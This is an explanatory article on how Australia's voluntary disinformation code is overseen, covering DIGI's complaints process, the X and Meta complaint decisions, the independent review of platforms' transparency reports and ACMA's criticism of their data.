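# How Australia's voluntary disinformation code is overseen: DIGI's transparency reports and complaints committee

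## Who runs the code and how a complaint is handled

The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation is a voluntary industry code in which technology companies promise to limit the harm that false content causes on their services in Australia. The Digital Industry Group Inc. (DIGI), a non-profit association that advocates for the digital industry, wrote and administers the code, which it launched on 22 February 2021 and revised in December 2022. Companies that sign the code, called signatories, publish transparency reports, normally every year, on what they did to keep their commitments. Members of the public can complain to DIGI if they think a signatory has broken its commitments. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the federal media regulator, monitors the code and reports on it to government but cannot enforce it.

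### Origin and definitions

In its December 2019 response to the competition regulator's inquiry into digital platforms, the government asked the major platforms for a voluntary code on disinformation and on showing users which news is credible. It assigned ACMA to oversee the work. DIGI (2023) says in a submission to the communications department that eight companies worked with it on the text.

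The original wording is in DIGI's *Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation* (2021), where the two central terms have these meanings:

- Disinformation is digital content that is verifiably false, misleading or deceptive, that spreads among users through "inauthentic behaviours", and whose spread is reasonably likely to cause harm.
- Misinformation is digital content, often legal, that is verifiably false, misleading or deceptive, that users spread, and whose spread is reasonably likely to cause harm even if nobody clearly intends it.

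Inauthentic behaviour means spam and other deceptive, manipulative or bulk aggressive conduct, some of it automated. A false claim about a vaccine is therefore disinformation when a network of fake accounts spreads it, but misinformation when someone who believes it does. The code's definition of disinformation does not require intent to deceive. ACMA's third report to government, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat misinformation and disinformation* (2024), uses the word in its more familiar sense of falsehood that people spread deliberately. In its 2023 submission, DIGI urged the government to drop intent from a proposed law and look at behaviour instead, arguing that platforms can apply an objective test more easily.

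The 2021 text also defines harm narrowly, as an imminent and serious threat to democratic processes, such as voting, or to public goods such as health, public safety, the protection of vulnerable groups and the environment. A false story about a celebrity's divorce falls outside the code even if many people share it.

The code does not cover private messages, email or business software. Signatories also generally do not have to act on satire, educational material, content authorised by an Australian government, political advertising, or news from publishers with a published editorial code. No signatory has to delete lawful content merely because it is false.

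### Commitments and signatories

The code has seven objectives. Every signatory must commit to two of them, providing safeguards against harm (objective 1) and publicising what it does (objective 7). The other five are optional and cover cutting off advertising money for disinformation, dealing with fake accounts and bots, helping users judge sources, showing who pays for political advertisements, and supporting independent research. A new signatory has three months to nominate on a form the commitments it will be bound by and briefly explain any it leaves out. Twitch, a live-streaming service, accepted everything except the commitment on political advertising, because it does not carry such advertising. A company may drop a commitment, or leave the code altogether, by notifying DIGI.

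The requirements of the first objective became clearer over time. In the 2021 text, the compulsory part was a general duty to adopt measures that reduce users' exposure to false content, such as labelling, demotion in rankings and human review. On the nomination form, DIGI had filled in "yes" only for that duty and the annual report. By 2023, DIGI also listed published policies and a way for users to report content that violates them as mandatory. This matters for complaints because a missing reporting tool is one of the few breaches that an ordinary user can discover unaided.

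How often a signatory must report depends on its size. By 2024, signatories with more than one million monthly active users in Australia had to report every year, while smaller ones had to provide an initial report and an update when something material changed. ACMA complained that it was hard to tell which companies fell into which group, because the code does not require signatories to disclose their user numbers.

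The list of signatories has changed several times. Gizmodo Australia reported in October 2021 that Adobe and Apple had joined since the code began that year. In August 2023 there were eight signatories: Adobe, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Redbubble, TikTok and X, formerly Twitter. X lost its signatory status that November after a complaint. Twitch signed in February 2024 and Legitimate, which makes an AI tool for journalists, signed in May. ACMA counted nine signatories in September 2024. ACMA's *Disinformation and misinformation*, a data report that accompanied its fourth report to government in 2025, lists eight, without Legitimate. Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code* says there were seven by the time of ACMA's fifth annual report to government.

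The code's signatories and DIGI's members are overlapping but different groups, although news reports sometimes treat them as one. In 2023 DIGI named its founding members as Apple, eBay, Google, Linktree, Meta, Snap, Spotify, TikTok, X and Yahoo. Five of these (eBay, Linktree, Snap, Spotify and Yahoo) had not signed the code, while Adobe, Microsoft and Redbubble had signed it but are not on the membership list. DIGI membership therefore does not commit a company to the code. In 2023 ACMA wrote to companies including Snap, Spotify and Yahoo to encourage them to sign, but none of those three was a signatory in September 2024.

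### The oversight added in October 2021

At launch the code had no working complaints system. Signatories had promised to set one up within six months, by 22 August 2021, and to create a process for removing companies that did not comply. DIGI announced the new arrangements seven weeks late, on Monday 11 October, at a politically awkward time. BusinessLIVE's *Big Tech-backed group launches misinformation adjudication panel in Australia* (2021) reports that Prime Minister Scott Morrison had called social media "a coward's palace" the week before. The day before the announcement, the government had said it was considering whether to make platforms legally liable for what their users publish.

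DIGI opened a complaints portal, a form on its website where the public can allege a breach. It also appointed a Complaints Sub-committee of three independent members to decide these complaints. InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation efforts slammed as ‘woefully inadequate’* names Anne Kruger and Victoria Rubensohn among them. DIGI also added an independent reviewer to check the claims in each transparency report before it is published and to advise signatories on better reporting. ACMA (2021) welcomed the changes, and its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, called the portal an important step.

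The Administration Sub-committee is a separate body that includes representatives of the signatories. The 2021 code provided for them to meet with independent members every six months to review how signatories were meeting their commitments. If the independent reviewer cannot verify a claim in a report, the reviewer tells the sub-committee. ACMA noted in 2024 that DIGI had begun to disclose how often the sub-committee met and what it considered, and that signatories would now brief the sub-committee on material changes to their services and policies.

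DIGI appoints the independent people in this structure. Reset.Tech Australia's *Misinformation and Disinformation Will Not Be Combatted With Industry Codes* (2024) describes DIGI as an association "composed of and funded by the platforms", so any money DIGI spends on administering the code ultimately comes from the industry. Reset.Tech Australia is an advocacy and research group and the scheme's most persistent complainant, but its description is consistent with DIGI's description of itself as an industry association.

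### What ACMA can and cannot do

ACMA is separate from the code's administration and complaints process. It publishes assessments of the transparency reports, writes to companies with questions, encourages other companies to sign, and advises the government. It has also drafted common measures that it would like signatories to report against.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) cannot make a company sign the code, hand over data or change its practices, and it cannot penalise breaches. In June 2021 it asked the government for formal powers to gather information, and for reserve powers to register and enforce industry codes and to set its own standards if a voluntary code failed. A bill to grant such powers did not pass in 2024.

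After stabbing attacks in April of that year at a shopping centre in Bondi Junction and a church in Wakeley, both in Sydney, ACMA asked the signatories and six large non-signatories how they had dealt with misinformation about the attacks. Eleven companies replied, in varying detail. ACMA's list of respondents does not include X, Telegram or Redbubble, although Redbubble was a signatory at the time. ACMA had no power to compel any of the companies to answer.

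### How a complaint moves through the system

The procedure comes from DIGI's 2021 *Terms of reference for Complaints Facility and Complaints Sub-committee*. Reset.Tech Australia quotes the document's main definitions, and the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) sets out the steps for consumers in a guide from about the start of 2022.

A complainant must be over 18, or the parent or carer of someone aged at least 14. The complaint must be about a signatory, and the complainant must submit it through the portal within six months of discovering the problem. ACCAN (2021) objected at the launch that people needed a Google account to use the portal, even though Google was one of the companies they might want to complain about.

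DIGI then decides whether the complaint is eligible. Under the terms of reference, an eligible complaint is one from the public about either a material breach of the code or a lesser breach, which usually concerns one of the optional commitments. In 2024, however, DIGI said on its website that it accepted complaints only from people who believed a signatory had "materially breached" its commitments. Someone who read only the website could reasonably conclude that a lesser breach was not worth reporting.

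A material breach is a serious failure, such as a signatory giving materially false information in its transparency report, without reasonable excuse, about the measures it has taken or will take to comply. DIGI's example is a false statement, express or implied, that a policy or product was in place in Australia or had particular characteristics. The complainant must show that the information is materially false. The Complaints Sub-committee dismissed Reset.Tech Australia's complaint against Meta because the group had not shown this about Meta's statement.

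DIGI does not accept complaints about individual pieces of content. Suppose a woman in Brisbane sees a video on a signatory's platform falsely telling people that they can vote by text message, and she uses DIGI's form to ask for its removal. The video could cause people to lose their votes, which is the kind of harm the code addresses. DIGI will still reject her complaint and tell her to report the video to the platform, because neither DIGI nor the sub-committee reviews a company's decisions about particular posts.

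Her neighbour sees the same video and tries to report it to the platform. He searches the menus and help pages but finds no way to report false content of any kind, so he takes screenshots and sends them to DIGI. His complaint is eligible because the platform promised all its users a way to report such content and has not provided one. He does not have to prove that the video is false.

Once DIGI accepts a complaint, the platform has up to six weeks to respond. A complainant unhappy with the response then has 30 days to escalate the matter to DIGI. If both sides use all their time, the complaint returns to DIGI after about ten weeks. If it concerns a false claim about voting, the election could easily be over by then. The procedure suits complaints about lasting faults in a company's systems but is of little use in an emergency.

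DIGI refers a complaint about a material breach to the Complaints Sub-committee. Its members can ask the signatory for information and documents, hear from both sides and seek outside help. In the case against X, they had RMIT CrossCheck, a verification team, survey the company's website. But ACMA has pointed out that nobody can compel a signatory to cooperate with an investigation under a voluntary code.

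If the members find a breach, the usual remedy is for the company to fix the fault. The heaviest sanction is withdrawal of signatory status. There are no fines, and a company that loses its status can continue operating in Australia as before. It also no longer has to publish a transparency report, so the worst offender ends up disclosing less than the companies that complied. ACMA called the sanction "a blunt instrument" for this reason.

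Most of the code's objectives are optional, so complainants need to know which ones a company has accepted before they can say that it broke its commitments. In 2024 ACMA recommended that DIGI make this clearer on its website. It also wanted a clearer route from the platforms' own complaint systems to DIGI's for complaints that should go further.

### An industry body as gatekeeper

The platforms fund the association that screens complaints about them. DIGI says it does not decide those complaints. When the scheme opened, its managing director, Sunita Bose, said the industry wanted to strengthen the code with "independent oversight from experts, and public accountability". DIGI keeps some distance at the later stage. According to its statement on the X case in November 2023, which the blog North Coast Voices reproduced, DIGI attended the sub-committee's meeting as an observer and secretary.

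That addresses the decision but not the initial screening. Reset.Tech Australia's lawyers pointed out that DIGI could reject a complaint about a transparency report at the outset by concluding that the information in it was not materially false, which is the question the independent members are there to decide. This is worse for the complainant because the sub-committee can ask a company for documents only after DIGI has found the complaint eligible. Until then, an outsider has to make the case from public sources or their own research.

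DIGI let serious complaints by Reset.Tech Australia against X and Meta through to the sub-committee, although both companies were DIGI members. But Reset.Tech is an organised group and had research to support its complaints, so these cases are a poor guide to how DIGI screens a complaint from a member of the public who has only a few screenshots.

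## The complaints against X and Meta

In November 2023, two years after DIGI set it up, the Complaints Sub-committee made its first decision, upholding a complaint by Reset.Tech Australia against X. In April 2024 it dismissed Reset.Tech Australia's complaint against Meta.

### X and the missing reporting tool

In October 2023 Australians voted on the Voice, a proposed body to advise parliament and government on matters affecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. X had a civic integrity policy that prohibited misleading people about how to take part in a vote, suppressing turnout and intimidating voters. According to Reset.Tech Australia's *Statement on removal of X's signatory status*, the group noticed on 26 September that users could no longer report political misinformation to X. It tried to contact the company the next day, and complained to DIGI on 5 October, nine days before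 the vote.

X still prohibited certain kinds of misleading posts during a referendum campaign, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023), whose Centre for Media Transition had helped DIGI write the code. Reset.Tech complained that users had no public tool for reporting posts that broke this rule. It relied on Outcome 1C, a compulsory part of the code that requires signatories to have procedures for users to report content that violates their policies.

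According to DIGI's statement on the case, which North Coast Voices reproduced, DIGI checked X's website when the complaint arrived and confirmed that the tool was missing. It accepted the complaint as eligible and notified the sub-committee on 6 October. The members then asked RMIT CrossCheck to survey the website, and it also found no public channel for reporting misinformation about politics.

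The sub-committee met Reset.Tech and DIGI over Zoom on 13 November. An X executive had confirmed they would attend but withdrew less than two hours beforehand, citing ill health. X had made no written submission. It promised to lodge documents in its defence the next day but never did. The members sent X questions to answer by 21 November and received no answers or explanation. On 27 November, with the tool still missing, they withdrew X's signatory status and called its refusal to engage "disappointing and irresponsible".

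The case took 53 days, and the referendum was over nine days in. DIGI established the central fact almost immediately, so most of the remaining time went on procedure and waiting for X. Although the complaint was simple and the complainant experienced, the process did not get the tool restored before people voted.

### Why the committee did not rule on content

The members wrote that they had "focused solely" on whether the public had a way to report breaches of X's policies. They did not consider whether any particular post was misinformation, as iTnews' *X kicked from disinformation code for "serious breach"* also reported.

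The decision was limited in this way because Reset.Tech had complained about a missing tool, and DIGI does not accept complaints about individual posts under the code. The limit also made the decision easier to defend. The Voice campaign was bitterly contested, and a panel appointed by DIGI would have had trouble persuading both sides that it could judge which of their claims were false. The panel could find that X's menus lacked an option without taking a position on the referendum.

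The decision therefore does not establish how much false material circulated on X during the campaign, or whether the missing tool changed what anyone saw. If X had restored the tool but ignored every report, the committee could not have found this kind of breach.

The terms of reference made the penalty fairly predictable. They allow the committee to withdraw a company's status when a breach is serious and the company refuses to cooperate or fix it, or when correction is impossible. One of their examples of a serious breach is failing for an extended period, without reasonable excuse, to give the public a way to report violations. X had done almost exactly this. The members also refused to give X a chance to make amends, saying that "no correction made now could remedy the breach", presumably because the vote had already taken place.

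### What removal cost X

X lost its place in the voluntary scheme and the right to present itself as following the code. InnovationAus reporter Joseph Brookes pointed out in *Musk shtick* that X was also free of its reporting commitments. UTS (2024) said that no rules about misinformation and disinformation now applied to X in Australia.

Reset.Tech's executive director, Alice Dawkins, told B&T that X's removal was "a sombre occasion" and a last resort (*Disinformation Regulation Called For After X Kicked Out Of Social Self-Reg Code*). ACMA thought the decision reinforced the code's integrity but showed the limits of voluntary arrangements. As of September 2024, ACMA knew of no formal response from X to the decision, and X had not answered ACMA's enquiries about it.

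The consequences for the public became clearer after the Sydney stabbing attacks of April 2024. ACMA met X about its response to the false claims that spread afterwards, but X did not supply the information ACMA had requested. The omission mattered because some of the misinformation about the Bondi Junction attack appeared to have started on X before reaching other platforms. X's removal from the code is not a good explanation for its failure to respond, since it had been just as unresponsive while it was a signatory. But after the removal, DIGI could no longer find X in breach of its commitments under the code.

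A separate dispute shows how a legal duty can add a financial penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, fined X more than $600,000 in October 2023 for giving inadequate answers to questions about its online safety measures. X did not pay, so the regulator sought a civil penalty in the Federal Court, and X responded by seeking judicial review. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s X loses Australia child protection compliance lawsuit* (2026) reports that a court upheld the fine in May 2026, after X admitted that it had broken the law. Although the case took nearly three years, X was penalised for failing to answer questions properly, whereas a similar failure had ended its obligations under the voluntary code.

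X does not seem to have returned to the code. It is not among the seven companies named in MLex's *Big Tech platforms block 'millions of fake accounts' in Australia* (2026), a summary of the annual report DIGI published that June.

### Meta and the warning labels

The complaint against Meta concerned one sentence in its 2023 transparency report, where the company said that it "applies a warning label to content found to be false" by outside fact-checking organisations. Reset.Tech argued that Meta labels particular posts, and that other posts making the same false claim often carry no label.

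The dispute depends on how the labelling works. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, explains that after fact-checkers find a post false, Meta uses AI to look for identical or nearly identical posts. If fact-checkers reject a post claiming that voters must bring a passport to the polling place, the software should find copies of it. But it may miss a post that makes the same claim in slightly different words, or one that shows the same words in a different colour.

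Reset.Tech collected 152 posts that repeated claims fact-checkers had already rejected, and reported them to Meta. According to Information Age, only 8 per cent of the posts, about 12, carried labels. InnovationAus describes all 152 as posts that Meta had failed to label. Either account is good evidence that repeated claims can go unlabelled, but Reset.Tech chose the posts rather than sampling them at random, so the test cannot show how often this happens across Facebook.

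The group also surveyed people on how they understood Meta's sentence. More of them thought it meant that Meta labels all content that fact-checkers have found false than thought it referred only to particular posts.

Reset.Tech Australia first wrote to Meta in November 2023. Its *Statement on our complaint against Meta* lists three requests: an explanation of the labelling system, Australian data on it in the next transparency report, and a public correction. Meta agreed to add an explanation to its next report, due in May 2024, but declined to provide further data or issue a correction. Reset.Tech then complained to DIGI.

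The sub-committee met on 26 March 2024 without reaching a decision. It dismissed the complaint on 15 April, saying Reset.Tech had "produced no convincing evidence that Meta’s transparency report contained false statements" (quoted in InnovationAus). The members noted that Meta had already published information about its labelling and fact-checking. They also said Reset.Tech had rejected "a fair and reasonable offer" from Meta to include more about the outcomes of this work in its next report.

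The committee was right on one sensible reading of the sentence. Fact-checkers examine particular posts, so "content found to be false" can mean only those posts and close copies of them, not a reworded version that no fact-checker has seen. Meta did not write that it labels every repetition of a false claim, and a reader who wanted to know what the labels covered could look up the process.

Meta's figures, which ACMA charted in 2024, give this reading some support. Meta reported labelling about 9 million pieces of content on Facebook in Australia in 2022 and 9.2 million in 2023, based on articles by Australian fact-checkers. These totals include reshares. Meta clearly labels far more posts than fact-checkers examine themselves, but the totals do not show how many repeats went unlabelled, which was Reset.Tech's point. Brookes reports in *Big tech's platform fact checking 'stalling' in Australia*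 that around 3 million fewer items were labelled on Facebook and Instagram in 2024.

Reset.Tech disputed the committee's account of the offer. It said that Meta had proposed only "a few sentences of additional narrative language" and no data that would let outsiders check its claims. Reset.Tech said it had thanked Meta for the suggestion but still asked for a correction. In both accounts, Meta offered to add something and refused to correct the earlier report. They differ on whether the addition would have been useful.

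The offer has little bearing on whether the original sentence was false. It matters more to the remedy, though it would have helped readers of the 2024 report without correcting the 2023 report.

The two sides also described the March meeting differently. Reset.Tech said the committee had met to decide whether the complaint was eligible, a decision the terms of reference give to DIGI, and that nobody told it of any later hearing. DIGI said the committee had completed its inquiries, so it is unclear whether the complaint was found ineligible or failed after a full examination. In the X case, the committee's published statement had listed each step and its date.

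After the dismissal, Reset.Tech accused DIGI of a conflict of interest. Sunita Bose, DIGI's managing director, replied in Information Age that DIGI had "strict firewalls in place". She said DIGI pays the sub-committee's members, but they are "contractually independent" and DIGI has no vote on their decisions. Reset.Tech amended its statement at DIGI's request to make clear that the committee had made the decision, and added that, unlike Meta, it was happy to publish corrections.

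### Whether the committee set the bar too high

Reset.Tech had already said that the words "materially false" effectively protected platforms from complaints. In September 2024 it expanded on this in a briefing prepared with legal counsel, which compared the committee's test with section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law. That section prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be so.

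As Reset.Tech Australia explains, courts applying section 18 ask whether the conduct as a whole has a sufficient tendency to lead the people exposed to it into error. A literally true sentence can break the rule if it gives a false impression. A real chance of misleading people is enough, but merely confusing them is not. A company can break the rule without intending to mislead, and nobody has to prove that a particular person was misled.

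On this argument, Meta's sentence is arguably misleading under section 18 because it could lead people to believe that Meta labels all content containing a claim that fact-checkers have rejected. The committee nevertheless found no evidence that the sentence was materially false, so it must have applied a stricter test than consumer law does. A transparency report could therefore mislead the public in the legal sense and still comply with the code.

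The briefing weakens this argument by concluding that the wording of DIGI's rules does "not necessarily impose a different or higher standard". Courts treat "false or misleading" in the consumer law as equivalent to "misleading or deceptive", and a statement can be false even if the person making it does not know it is untrue. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors, but section 18 does not cover trivial or passing errors either. The claim that the committee was stricter therefore depends on the result of the case.

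The committee might instead have applied a test just like section 18 and decided that the sentence would not mislead the likely readers of a transparency report, many of whom are regulators, journalists and researchers. It might also have found the survey unconvincing. Its published reasons refer to "false statements" rather than to the impression the report gave, which fits Reset.Tech's theory slightly better, but they are too brief to show which explanation is right.

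DIGI's own example of a material breach gives Reset.Tech a stronger argument, because it covers implied as well as express false statements. If readers generally take Meta's sentence as a promise to label every repeat of a rejected claim, the sentence arguably implies that promise, and the survey is evidence of what it implies. None of the committee's reasons quoted in InnovationAus and Information Age addresses the survey. A brief explanation from the committee would have helped future complainants know whether this kind of evidence counts.

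The briefing stops short of accusing Meta of breaking consumer law. It uses section 18 only as a standard of comparison.

### An absent button and an ambiguous sentence

The complaints differed mainly in what Reset.Tech had to prove. In the X case, anyone with an account could look for the reporting tool. Reset.Tech, DIGI and RMIT CrossCheck all found the same thing, and nobody disputed what it meant. In the Meta case, the parties disagreed about what "content" meant in one sentence. A full count of labelled and unlabelled repeats might have shown how far the practice fell short of the broader reading, but Meta held that evidence. The independent reviewer could not supply it either, because that role is apparently limited to claims that can be checked publicly.

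X ignored the process, and the committee cited X's refusal to cooperate as one reason for the penalty. Meta negotiated, and the committee counted Meta's offer in its favour. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of cooperation from that of better evidence. X would probably have been found in breach even if it had cooperated, but it might have kept its status by restoring the tool promptly.

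Reset.Tech's opinion of the system changed with the results. It thanked the sub-committee and DIGI for their "professionalism" in the X case. After the Meta decision, Dawkins said that platforms "can say what they like in their Transparency Reports". That is an overstatement, since a company that claimed to have a policy it did not have would still breach the rules. A complaint is harder to decide when the statement is loosely true and testing it requires internal data, and the Meta decision gives complainants little reason to bring such complaints.

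### Why so few people complain

ACMA concluded from figures in DIGI's May 2024 annual report that the sub-committee had considered only two complaints, those against X and Meta. The portal had by then been open for more than two and a half years. Both complaints came from one organisation, so no complaint from an ordinary user had reached the independent members. ACMA said that complaint numbers seemed low given public concern about misinformation. It cited a survey in which 75 per cent of Australians were concerned about the problem in 2024, up from 69 per cent in 2022.

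Before either case began, ACMA noted in its July 2023 report, which Reset.Tech Australia quotes, that few complaints had come in. It questioned whether the complaints facility was effective and whether people knew that it existed or what it covered. DIGI later described in its annual report a social media advertising campaign to make the code better known.

Consumer advocates had worried about access to the complaints process from the start. Besides objecting to the need for a Google account, ACCAN asked every signatory in October 2021 to state clearly on its platform where to report misinformation. Its research, released the following month, found that 34 per cent of Australians did not know where to complain about social media services. The question was about complaints in general, but people who do not know where to complain are unlikely to find a form on an industry association's website.

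Low awareness of the complaints portal is probably only part of the explanation. Two other problems would remain even if the portal were advertised. Most people who come across misinformation want somebody to deal with a particular post, and DIGI rejects complaints about individual posts. People complaining about a company's systems need to know what the company promised, but InnovationAus quotes ACMA's 2023 finding that, after more than two years, users still had "no accessible way" to find out what a signatory had committed to under each outcome.

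The platforms' own complaint systems were hard to assess too. In a submission to DIGI's first review of the code, ACMA (2022) saw "a broad information gap" in signatories' explanations of how they handle user reports. By the 2024 reports, most signatories with relevant services had supplied some figures on reports, complaints or appeals, but TikTok and Twitch had not. ACMA regarded the 2022 review's omission of the complaints mechanism as a missed opportunity.

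When the portal opened in 2021, ACMA also worried that complaints about optional commitments would be treated differently from those about compulsory ones, and said the committee's remit might need to be widened. Neither case showed what would happen if a company broke an optional commitment, such as one to support independent research. The X case concerned a compulsory commitment, and the Meta case concerned an annual transparency report, which the code requires of large signatories such as Meta.

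MLex's summary of DIGI's June 2026 annual report mentions no further decision by the sub-committee. The summary is short, so it may have left out a dismissed complaint, but it would probably have mentioned the removal of another large platform.

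## The yearly transparency reports and who checks them

With so few complaints, most of what the public learns about a signatory's conduct under the code comes from the company's own transparency report.

### Who reports, and on what

Because signatories do not have to disclose their user numbers, ACMA used 2022 figures from the competition regulator for its 2024 report cards. According to those figures, Facebook had 21 million users, YouTube 20.4 million, Instagram and TikTok 10 million each, and Microsoft's LinkedIn 5.1 million. Meta, Google, TikTok and Microsoft are therefore well over the threshold of one million monthly users for yearly reporting. ACMA had no Australian user count for Adobe, Apple, Redbubble or Twitch, so outsiders cannot tell which of the four must report yearly and which choose to.

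According to Reset.Tech Australia's summary of the code's reporting template, a company first describes the year and the general state of false content, then lists its commitments and the services they cover. For each commitment, it reports the trends it observed, the steps it took and the results. Companies largely decide which figures to give, so two platforms can follow the template and produce reports that cannot be compared.

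According to DIGI's *Transparency reporting*, the first reports came out on 22 May 2021, three months after the code's launch. The next four rounds came out each May from 2022 to 2025, each covering the previous calendar year. DIGI also publishes its own annual report on the code, which includes a statement by the independent reviewer. The annual report for 2025 came out in June 2026.

### How the independent review works

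The first round of reports came out before DIGI created the role of independent reviewer. In later rounds, if the reviewer cannot verify a claim, the company can either amend the report and send it back for another check or explain in writing why it disagrees. DIGI publishes any such explanation alongside the report.

If a company reports that it introduced a warning label in Australia in March and the reviewer can find no sign of the label, the company might correct the claim, supply better evidence, or insist that it is right and give its reasons. The reviewer can therefore question a doubtful claim but cannot keep it out of the report.

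Hal Crawford reviewed the reports published from 2022 to 2024 and wrote best-practice guidelines for the companies. In March 2024 DIGI asked for the guidelines to be updated. The update added requests for companies to explain major policy changes and describe their efforts against AI-generated misinformation. In the next round of reports, Google described a tool for checking where an image came from, and Meta and TikTok described new labels for AI-generated content. ACMA linked this reporting to the revised guidelines, but noted that Meta and TikTok gave no figures on how the labels performed.

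In DIGI's 2024 annual report, Crawford wrote that it was "of considerable concern" that a major signatory still supplied only isolated annual figures. ACMA quotes this passage, which does not name the signatory. The company had argued that figures for several years would need commentary to put them in context. Crawford answered that this contradicted the core purpose of the reporting. He and ACMA had also repeatedly asked companies to adopt key performance indicators, measures of whether their efforts are succeeding. None had done so, and he concluded that "improvement of the reporting regime has stalled".

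DIGI appointed Crawford and published his criticism, which is good evidence that he could speak freely. But the companies had ignored his main recommendation for years. Shaun Davies took over as reviewer for the 2025 round.

### What the reviewer does not check

Reset.Tech Australia objects that the reviewer appears to confirm only claims that can be checked publicly, and does not judge the quality of a report or whether the company complied with the code. It wants the reviewer to see the companies' underlying data. ACMA also observed in 2024 that data validation and quality assurance seemed to fall outside the reviewer's role.

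DIGI presents the review and the guidelines as improvements to the reporting process. It announced the fifth round of reports in *Tech companies release latest data on misinformation fight under Australian code* (2025), citing investment in AI tools, new partnerships and labels for AI-generated content. A reviewer can usually confirm from public sources that companies took these steps, but without internal data it is harder to establish whether the steps worked.

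Some errors in the 2024 reports were much easier to find, yet they got through the review. Meta reported removing 180,000 items worldwide in 2021 for breaking its misinformation policies, but its report for that year had given the same number for Australian accounts alone. TikTok presented a set of 2022 figures as Australian, but ACMA concluded from TikTok's other publications that they were most likely global. Microsoft's complaint totals did not match its breakdowns. ACMA did not accuse the companies of trying to confuse anyone.

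ACMA found these problems by comparing public documents, which took considerable time but didn't require confidential data. The reviewer would have caught some of the errors in the same way if the job had included checking the arithmetic and comparing each report with the last. Reset.Tech is right, though, that the reviewer needs more access to test claims about effectiveness. The sentence about warning labels that led to the complaint against Meta had also been through a review.

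### ACMA's criticism in 2023 and 2024

ACMA's second report to government, in July 2023, concluded that the transparency reports were "not working to provide transparency", according to InnovationAus' *Big Tech misinformation reports ‘not working’*. By its third report, in September 2024, ACMA had collected the data from every transparency report since May 2021. ACMA called the platforms' reports inconsistent and their data patchy, and said Australians could not be confident that platforms were keeping their commitments.

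The reports gave no Australian figures for many commitments. ACMA found that Redbubble gave none for nine outcomes, the specific results that companies promise to work towards. Twitch gave none for eight, though it was reporting for the first time. TikTok gave none for six, and Google none for four.

Other figures were available one year but missing or different the next. TikTok divided its 2022 removals into medical, election and dangerous misinformation, and medical claims made up about 92 per cent of the 15,702 videos removed. In 2023 the total rose to 28,511, but TikTok no longer gave the breakdown. The Voice referendum took place that year, and the totals do not show whether false claims about voting contributed to the rise.

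In several cases the companies had already published better information in Europe. Google's European Union reports included how many views rule-breaking content received. Meta's included how often people started to share a Facebook post but stopped after seeing a fact-checking label. TikTok reported on its measures against fake likes and followers. None of this appeared in their Australian reports, so difficulty in collecting data does not fully explain the gaps.

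ACMA also praised some of the reporting. Meta reported that its reminders and other products about the Voice referendum had reached 12.7 million people on Facebook and 6.55 million on Instagram. ACMA also wanted to know how many people had seen posts that Meta identified as misinformation over the same period, because that would have made the figures more useful.

Microsoft reported three years of data on advertisements it rejected for containing or leading to disinformation. ACMA's chart, which labels the rejections as Australian, shows them rising from 191 million in 2021 to 1.33 billion in 2023. Microsoft attributed the growth to new network-wide policies and said expansion into new international markets may have contributed. The expansion explanation is odd for a count limited to Australia, and even this relatively good series would benefit from a clearer definition.

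### The draft measurement framework

Industry had made little progress, so ACMA began drafting its own measurement framework in early 2024. The draft covers the compulsory safeguards in objective 1 of the code and the optional commitments on fake accounts and other inauthentic behaviour in objective 3. Companies would first list their policies and systems in a standard form, then in later years report only changes to them. Every year, they would also all supply the same kinds of figures, such as how often they acted on misinformation, how many people it reached and how many complaints they received.

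Under the framework, each company would set its own performance targets. ACMA suggested that one company might aim to remove all violating misinformation within 48 hours, while another might aim to label it or show it to fewer people within 24 hours. Readers could then compare a company's results with its own target, which they cannot do with only a count of removals.

ACMA drew on the European Union's voluntary disinformation code, whose signatories describe their measures and report figures for each service. The signatories are also working on indicators for the whole industry. A 2023 pilot measured the prevalence and sources of disinformation on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

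In March 2024, ACMA hired outside experts to test the draft (Moonshot, 2024). ACMA reports that Moonshot concluded it was essentially infeasible to check the companies' figures independently or to collect the data without the companies' help. A common format would therefore make the reports easier to compare but not much easier to verify.

ACMA had hoped that companies would use the first version in their next reports. But in its 2025 discussion paper on the code, DIGI was still asking whether common metrics were achievable (UTS 2025).

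### The fourth and fifth reports

ACMA (2025) said when it announced its fourth report, completed in August 2025, that most signatories had modestly improved their Australian data. The improvement was small enough that the summary of the report, *Digital platforms’ efforts under voluntary arrangements to combat disinformation and misinformation* (2025), calls the information "consistent with previous years".

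According to the summary, the eight signatories' reports contained 170 datasets, of which 117, or 69 per cent, were specific to Australia. Only 27 of those 117 had data for three years or more, 25 from Microsoft and two from Redbubble. Google had 45 Australian datasets and TikTok 23, but none of these covered three years.

ACMA could still chart removals by Meta and TikTok over three years using figures from earlier reports, so the count seems to include only series that a company set out itself. To follow other figures over time, a reader has to find the old reports, copy out the numbers and check that the company has not changed what it counts.

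The number of datasets is also a poor guide to how much a company disclosed. Apple, which reports only on its news app, supplied 11. Meta supplied 10 for services that include Facebook and Instagram.

ACMA's fifth report, in 2026, found that most of the seven remaining signatories had provided a substantial proportion of Australian data. The amount of local data had grown over five years of reporting, but Telecompaper reports that ACMA still saw gaps in standard metrics and in how comparable the Australian data was. ACMA had been asking for consistent measures since before the code began.

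DIGI's June 2026 annual report has a similar weakness, at least in MLex's summary. It says platforms blocked millions of fake accounts in 2025 and that no major foreign disinformation campaign had yet targeted Australia. Readers can't tell from the number of blocked accounts how many fake accounts remained.

### Why a fall in removals is hard to interpret

ACMA's fourth report found that signatories were removing less misinformation in Australia. Its summary gives these figures for items removed:

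| Platform | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 91,000 | 9,700 | 350 |
| TikTok | 15,702 | 28,511 | 20,954 |
| YouTube | 2,000 | 20,000 | 5,169 |
| LinkedIn | 5,602 | 1,540 | 1,259 |
| Redbubble | 119 | 26 | 61 |

Total removals fell from about 114,000 in 2022 to about 28,000 in 2024, but Meta accounts for the whole fall. Removals by the other four platforms together rose from about 23,000 to 27,000.

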